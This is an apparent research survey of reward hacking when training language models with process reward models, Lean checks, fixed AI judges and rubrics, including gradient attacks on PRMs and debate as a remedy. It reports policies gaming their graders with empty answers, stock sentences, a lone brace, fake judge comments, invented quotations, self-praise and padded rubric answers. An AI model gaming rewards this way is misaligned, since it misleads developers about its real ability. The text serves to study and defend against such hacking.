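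For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues added a multiple of the progress score to the usual outcome reward. They trained two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, both over 7% more than with outcome rewards alone. Earlier PRMs with sampled labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. Training also needed about a sixth as many samples to match the outcome-only result. The 2B model was the better prover even for the 9B policy, which supports the claim that a prover can be too strong. The outcome reward was present throughout, so these results don't show how well progress scores would work alone.

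### Adding the scores or taking the lowest (PURE)

Training usually rewards each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, as in DeepSeekMath. With raw scores, ten steps at 0.9 total 9 and three steps at 0.9 total 2.7, so the policy can increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, both solutions receive 0.9, and adding a step cannot raise the reward.

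*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method based on this idea. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their worst step, and PURE applies the same rule during training. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and the steps after it receive 0. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that weights each step's score in proportion to exp(−score / T), so low scores count most. A smaller T brings the result closer to the true minimum.

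The table shows a nine-step solution from one of the training runs. The first three steps plan the work, and the other six carry it out. The first mistake is at step 5. The smooth column uses T = 1, while the training runs used T = 0.1. The exact column applies the rule to the same scores.

| Step | PRM score | Sum | Smooth minimum | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
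| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0 |

Training with the sum makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to plan at length and never solve anything. Both runs that used the sum collapsed at about training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

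Using the minimum makes every step of a flawed solution less likely, much as an outcome reward would. This is safer, but it gives up some of the detail that makes step scores attractive. Under the exact rule, the sound plan in the table loses as much as the first mistake.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on PRM800K and no answer key. They report an average accuracy of 49.3%, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as for training on checked answers. On one benchmark, the PRM run matched the checked-answer run in about 30% of the training steps.

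At about training step 270, however, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write irrelevant pleasantries, or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless sentence can score well even if nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Their accuracy figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the later decline.

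The choice of baseline can itself create a length bias. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score from every step. Solutions with more steps incurred this deduction more often, and the policy learned to put its whole answer into one very long step.

### Attacking the scorer (Reward Under Attack)

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how easily PRMs can be fooled. They tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Skywork estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen is meant to identify the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

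**Changed wording and logic.** The mildest test altered existing solutions or their questions without trying to raise the score. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit, four that kept the meaning and four that damaged it. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7B models.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
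| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording didn't affect either model's scores, as intended. Damaged logic affected them unevenly. Unfounded assumptions hardly changed Skywork's scores, and a missing question hardly changed Qwen's. The result for swapped questions is unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably detected them, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly failed to detect them, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

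They conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for Qwen, which lowered its score by 0.85 on average when the numbers no longer matched.

**Adversarial optimization.** The researchers then searched for short sequences of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. The search used the PRM's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the score, so an attacker would need access to the model's parameters. It ran on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition. The researchers then tried the same sequences on eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025. These are the scores before and after adding 100 tokens:

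| PRM | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Only the smallest PRM was vulnerable to the search. Similar sequences also scored well on it, so an optimizer wouldn't have to find one exact string. The larger Skywork model's scores changed only slightly, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low. But Qwen's scores may have fallen just because the search was poor, and a better one might succeed.

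In the last test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward and without deliberately searching for weaknesses in the PRM. With the 1.5B Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

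The policies scored well in different ways. The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty mathematics. The policy trained against Qwen wrote the same single sentence every time, stating that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopped. That sentence contains no mistake, so the response's lowest step score is perfect.

The model trained with PURE exploited the same weakness when it gave empty answers. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. If each step of an honest attempt has an independent 95% chance of passing the PRM, a one-step answer passes 95% of the time and a ten-step answer about 60% of the time. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it also rewards very short answers.

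Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, so the drop seems specific to what the policy had learned. The researchers attribute the other 57% to content, but this can hardly be correct mathematics, since accuracy stayed near zero. The 43% applies only to Skywork, because Qwen's policy had no style left to measure.

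These runs are close to a worst case. A 1.5B model almost never solves an AIME problem, so nearly every gain in PRM score had to come from wrong solutions. Cheng and colleagues' stronger model, working on easier problems, improved for over 200 steps before it began to exploit its PRM. The larger Skywork model, which resisted the token attack better, was not one of the two PRMs used for training. The results show that a PRM can pass a test on fixed solutions and still fail as the only reward, but not how quickly this would happen with a stronger policy or a better PRM.

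### Adding checked answers

An obvious response is to keep the PRM but also check some final answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied reference answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems, chosen at random, and gave the model an extra point during training for each of these it answered correctly.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answers to all problems, no PRM | PRM with 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
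| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The combination gave the best average for every model. The five-point lead in the middle row comes almost entirely from the AMC23 benchmark, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60% with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the combination was less than one point ahead. The gains of two to three points for the other models are probably a better guide to how much combining the rewards helps.

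The combined run also remained stable past the point where the PRM-only run failed, which may matter more than these gains. In the combined run, a policy that answers every problem with a pleasantry misses the extra point on one problem in ten, and presumably has no way to identify those problems.

Checking answers doesn't catch every problem, though. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and the collapse took only five updates. Withholding the reward from visibly repetitive solutions helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

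This remedy also requires problems with short answers, which proofs don't have.

### Rewarding the steps of a formal proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the goal or splits it into smaller ones. Lean runs the tactics and reports where one fails, so it can score steps without human labels, sampled continuations or a trained model.

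Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports as rewards. They trained two 7B models that write whole proofs in Lean. GRPO handles the outcome reward, which is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Each tactic also gets a score of its own:

- 1 if the whole proof succeeds
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
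- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

The procedure subtracts the group's success rate from this score and adds the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the kind of move.

If 2 of 8 proofs succeed, the success rate is 0.25 and every token of a failed proof has an outcome advantage of −0.58. A sound tactic in that proof adds −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 to its first token, for a total of −0.88. A faulty tactic adds −0.35, for a total of −0.93. Filling a failed proof with valid but pointless tactics doesn't help the policy, because even sound tactics have a negative score. But the totals for sound and faulty tactics differ by only 0.05, so the new term mostly repeats the outcome signal at the start of each tactic. The difference matters more if all eight proofs fail, because the tactic scores are then the only signal.

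The next table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on two collections of formal problems, MiniF2F and ProofNet. The second model is a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with extra supervised training.

| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
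| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Outcome and tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Adding tactic scores to the outcome reward improved results fairly consistently, but only by 0 to 1.3 points, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. When Kim and Yun gave sound and faulty tactics the same penalty, STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F and 18.1% of ProofNet. Most of the small improvement on MiniF2F may therefore come from extra weight on the first token rather than from knowing which step failed.

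Lean removes the main weakness that Tiwari and colleagues exploited, because fluent writing can't make an invalid tactic pass. It shows whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it advances the proof. Kim and Yun did not compare against a trained PRM because they lacked suitable labelled data in Lean.

### Using Lean to train a grader of ordinary proofs (LeanPRM)

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label the steps of such proofs and then trained a model on the labels. The procedure has three parts:

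1. A language model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step consists of an ordinary sentence and a matching piece of Lean code. The model never sees Lean's response, because it would then repair the very mistakes the researchers want to collect.
2. Lean checks the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
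3. A second model call reads the result. If the code failed only because of its syntax, the model gets one chance to fix it. If the code passed, the model checks that the sentences state the same mathematics.

Claude models wrote the proofs. The final collection contains 10,634 of them, with 152,005 labelled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs contain an error.

The verifier trained on this data reads only the sentences. It reasons about the proof, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. GRPO trains it with the reward

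r = 0.7 · (step score) + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a proof with an error, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier labels only step 6 incorrect, the step score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label gets a step score of zero on any proof with both correct and incorrect steps.

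Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared it with the same model trained for equally long on PRM800K's human labels.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step label right) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

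The first benchmark comes from the same procedure as the training data, so the other four are stronger evidence. LeanPRM leads on three of them and trails on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The two collections differ in their mathematics as well as their labels, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. Training on the same proofs with labels from an LLM judge would separate the effect of the labels from that of the mathematics, but the researchers haven't done this.

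A verifier that might one day supply rewards should also be able to pick a correct proof out of several. When choosing among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the PRM800K verifier (33.2%) or a random choice (32.4%).

The labels contain errors. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs that the procedure had marked correct, but found nothing wrong with 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. Many of those 20 had failed because of the Lean code, not the mathematics. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure belonged to a category of coding problems. Even in the two largest categories they kept, which account for roughly half of the remaining errors, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject sound steps.

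Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave using their verifier as a reward to future work, so it hasn't undergone anything like the third test in *Reward Under Attack*. DeepSeekMath-V2, however, trained a policy with rewards from a learned grader of whole proofs.

### What Lean can't check

Lean guarantees that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the English sentence beside it. A small translation error can turn a false claim into a true one, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. For example, the claim that a − b is never negative is false in general, but its Lean version is provable if a and b are natural numbers, because Lean then defines 3 − 5 as 0.

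Kim and Yun's models start from formal statements and write only Lean, so this problem arises just once, when somebody translates the original theorem. In LeanPRM it can arise at every step, and a language model judges whether the sentence and the code agree. The audit disputed only one of 52 accepted proofs, which is reassuring, but a Claude model was checking the work of other Claude models, and those models were not rewarded for passing the comparison. If training rewarded a policy for such paired proofs, the policy could gain by placing an easy piece of Lean code beside an unjustified sentence whenever the comparing model failed to notice the mismatch.

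### Scoring the model's own reasoning

Rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative to the people and programs that oversee a model. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends that automated graders in reinforcement learning should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade monitoring of that reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that does not.

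Using a PRM to score the chain of thought goes against this advice. Developers can still score the steps of a finished proof or solution, as long as they don't give the grader the reasoning that led to it.

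## Training against a fixed language-model judge

Developers who have neither labelled steps nor an answer key can ask an ordinary language model whether an answer is correct and use its reply as the reward. They usually keep this judge's parameters fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can learn over the whole run which wrong answers the judge accepts.

Wang measured how far this can go. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one solved 61%. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps in 12 policy–judge pairs, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges answered only Yes or No and did not see the correct answer.

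Before training, Wang fixed a cut-off score for each pair so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The table covers six of the 12 pairs. The false-positive rates come from answers sampled during training, and their "after" figures are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Held-out accuracy, before → step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, before → step 150 | False-positive rate, before → after |
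|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

The share of the smaller policy's answers that the 3B judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell. Averaged over repeated runs, no policy-judge pair gained more than 4 percentage points in held-out accuracy at any point in training.

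To test whether these policies could have learned much from any reward in so short a run, Wang repeated the training with a program that rewarded correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved under them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had another cause. But it still solved 32% of the problems after training on correct answers, so the judges do seem to have caused the falls to 9% and 2%.

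Much of this would not have been visible in the training logs. Under the 3B judge, the smaller policy's training accuracy rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. During training, the policy samples each token in proportion to its probability, while the held-out test always takes the most probable token. When Wang tested both methods on the same problems after 50 steps, accuracy had risen by 13 points with sampling but by only 0.4 points with the most probable tokens. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured, which helps anyone who samples answers but adds few new solutions.

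### What acceptance comes to mean

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 33 of them right, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers. At a false-positive rate of 26.5%, it accepts about 26 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 60% of the accepted answers are right. At a false-positive rate of 86%, it accepts the same 26 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so the share falls to 31%.

That share is lower than the 33% of all answers that are right, so acceptance has become slight evidence against an answer. The two error rates, 86% and 20%, add up to more than 1, and in Cai and colleagues' analysis the average training signal reverses once the sum passes 1. The real judge probably accepted more than 80% of right answers by the end, since it had become more lenient overall. If it accepted all of them, the share would be 36%, and acceptance would still be only weak evidence that an answer is right.

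In one example, the larger policy had to add up the pictures that three people drew. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored the answer 0.82. An AI agent sorted 220 accepted answers that were counted as wrong, and found that the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Policies trained against process reward models often ended up producing stock phrases or empty answers. The wrong answers accepted here still looked like ordinary attempts, which makes the problem harder to notice.

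### The judge's own skill, or the gap between judge and policy

Some judges failed much sooner than others, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. If that is right, a judge that works today may fail once the policy improves, and developers will have to keep replacing it. The other explanation is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their source, in which case a good enough judge could supervise a policy stronger than itself.

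In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give the gap account, writing that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that, rose to 72.6%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. Well before the halfway point of training, about 90% of its answers contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic.

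Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and hacking emerged faster. But they kept the same policy, so the weaker judge was both worse at telling answers apart and less capable relative to the policy, and either account would predict the faster hacking.

Wang tried to separate the two by comparing different policies and judges. The measure of a judge's skill is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The gap in the judge's favour is

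gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The last two rows of the next table use the "fooled fraction", which is the increase in the false-positive rate divided by the largest possible increase.

| | 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 7B judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC before training | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Policy's accuracy before training | 33% | 61% |
| Gap in the judge's favour | 2.40 | 1.49 |
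| Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Fooled fraction in steps 101 to 150 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge failed about 3.5 times sooner than the other judge, even though it had the larger advantage over its policy. If the size of that advantage determined how long a judge lasted, the 3B judge should have lasted longer. A second comparison, also planned in advance, gave a result in the same direction.

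Over all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and Wang couldn't distinguish it from zero. Even so, the data don't rule out that the gap matters as much as the AUC, because the AUC is part of the formula for the gap and the study had only two policies.

The evidence favours the judge's own skill when the judge is at least as able as the policy, but there is little evidence about the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is less able. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%, so there was hardly any gap to test. That judge also came from a different model family. The study used small models, a single dataset and only two to four runs per pair, and its judges replied in one word without reasoning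 first.

Either account suggests using a stronger judge, and this did help. Within each model family, the larger judge ended with a lower fooled fraction, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo-2 judge. Even the Qwen2.5 judge came to accept nearly half of that policy's wrong answers.

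### Adding a critic

A judge that reads only a persuasive solution sees no argument against it. Kenton and colleagues addressed this by training the same model in two roles, a solver that writes the solution and a critic that argues it is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

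The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, and the researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped in this setting, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. Training with a critic was slower, partly because the critic took up half of each batch.

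The researchers also tested two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the plain judge. Hacking came faster when the judge compared two solutions. When the solver had to write numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Judges that see the correct answer

Giving a judge the correct answer should help it catch a wrong total, such as 31 in place of 41, but Wang didn't test this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used judges that compare an answer with the correct one, and policies still learned to exploit some of these judges with responses that were not plausible solutions. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

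A judge may have many such loopholes, and Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Their reasoning is that training can reinforce a loophole only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the loophole's exposure:

exposure = (share of the policy's responses that use it) × (judge's false-positive rate for it)

In one test, they taught a policy to write the brace in 2% of its training examples and "Thought process:" in 1%. If the policy then produces them at the same rates, a training step with 256 responses gives these expected rewards:

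| Response | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone opening brace | 2% | 69% | 3.5 |
| "Thought process:" | 1% | 86% | 2.2 |

The judge accepts "Thought process:" more often, but the brace earns more rewards, and the policy exploited the brace first in both runs.

The main experiment used seven judges and 14 loopholes across 36 runs. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers mixed the loopholes into the policy's training examples in varying amounts, so that the loophole with the highest false-positive rate was often not the one the policy used most frequently. In 12 runs, the policy came to exploit a loophole. The first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in 2.

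Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the responses to easy ones. Because acceptance was rarer on hard problems, GRPO gave an accepted loophole there about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones. This fits the earlier example of a single false acceptance in a group of failures.

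The policy had to learn the loopholes first, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary training. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model used any of the 14 loopholes, and the three control runs without added loopholes showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In most runs, examples with loopholes replaced about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy. In the later two-loophole tests, they replaced only 3% to 3.8%, and exposure still predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

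The same idea may explain why Wang's policies needed no such preparation. At the start of training, about 76% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong. The 3B judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers, so it accepted about 13 wrong answers among the 64 in each training step. Ordinary mistakes were by far the loophole the policy was most likely to find, but a test with a list of strange strings would have missed them.

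Testing before training also doesn't remove the loopholes it finds. Lyu and colleagues blocked one loophole by rule and correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit next in three of four runs. In the two runs where they blocked the loophole that the policy had first exploited, it began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than before. A loophole that starts with low exposure can also take over later if the judge accepts it more often.

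Choosing a judge with few loopholes from the start may work better. xVerify, a model with 0.5 billion parameters built to check answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6, a general model with 35 billion parameters, accepted the lone brace on 85%.

### Rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer for a judge to compare a response with. For these tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This replaces one vague judgement with several specific ones, but a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric.

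Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met. The table gives the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

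| Judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judges mostly made three kinds of mistake. For example, if a criterion requires the response to name a drug and its dose, a judge might accept a response that names only the drug, infer a dose that the response never gives, or accept a general remark about medication. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often as the weak one.

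These experiments also bear on the dispute over the gap between policy and judge. When the researchers trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge on the medical questions, the share of unjustified credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. If the gap determined how fast policies learn to exploit the judge, the share should have risen more for these larger policies. The result is further evidence that the judge itself matters, though the researchers ran each configuration only once.

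A stronger judge doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should include, and less than 9% was on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it was wrong.

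Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, but they haven't tested this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy has no fixed list to exploit.

When a judge has many unknown biases, it is hard to study how reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a training environment with one known bias. One judge scores a response against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 if the response has a certain feature, such as self-praise. A self-praising response that scores 0.4 on the rubric then gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.8 without self-praise.

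The experiments covered four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started early when the favoured feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones. Self-praise was initially less common in good responses, so training for quality worked against it, and hacking began only after step 450.

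Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by doctors, from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Noticing hacking during training

The CHERRL researchers also built an AI agent that reads the training logs and looks for changes between early and late responses. It has access to the total reward but not the separate bonus. In four of six runs, its estimate of when hacking began fell within the range the researchers worked out from the hidden scores. In the other two, it was off by five and six steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each response separately missed the hacking in three runs. The agent doesn't repair the reward. Each of its test runs had only one artificial bias.

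Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak judge, it stopped rising around when the reference models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept growing. Developers could use this measure to decide when to stop training, although it can't show that the rubric contains the right criteria.

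### Whether benchmarks identify good judges

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a policy against it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most questions, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

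The researchers used trained scoring models to test whether the benchmark predicts how useful an evaluator is. When 113 of these models each picked the best of 16 responses, the quality of their choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. When the researchers used 17 of the models to train policies, the benchmark helped only to identify the poor ones. Models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies.

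Some of the scoring models with the highest benchmark scores did badly in training because they had a different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for success in training. They report the best version of each policy from any point in training, so their results can't show which scoring models would have failed later.

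Lyu and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, was right 97.9% of the time, while the original model it was built from was right 93.3%. But the fine-tuned model accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned model in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

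Wang's AUC was more useful, probably because it was computed on the policy's own answers and the later exploits were ordinary mistakes of the same kind. In a follow-up test, it correctly ranked three further judges by how much the policy would fool them, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. A sensible test would therefore include the policy's own wrong answers as well as known tricks, though it still couldn't cover mistakes the policy has yet to learn.

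### Updating the judge

Developers could deal with new mistakes by updating the judge during training, as Shao and colleagues did with their scoring model in *DeepSeekMath*. None of the judge experiments above tested this. Kenton and colleagues mention it as an alternative to debate and expect debate to work better as models improve, but they didn't compare the two. Mahmoud and colleagues leave updating the rubric to later work.

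Updating the judge requires reliable labels for the policy's latest answers. Labels from the old judge may pass its mistakes on to the new one. People can label a small sample, and DeepSeekMath-V2 adds meta-verification, which checks whether the faults a grader reports are real.

### From one answer to several rounds

Nearly all these policies received their reward for a single answer. The main exception is the version of debate in which the solver replies to the critic. None of these experiments tested a model that revises its work over many rounds, so applying the results to such a model is an inference.

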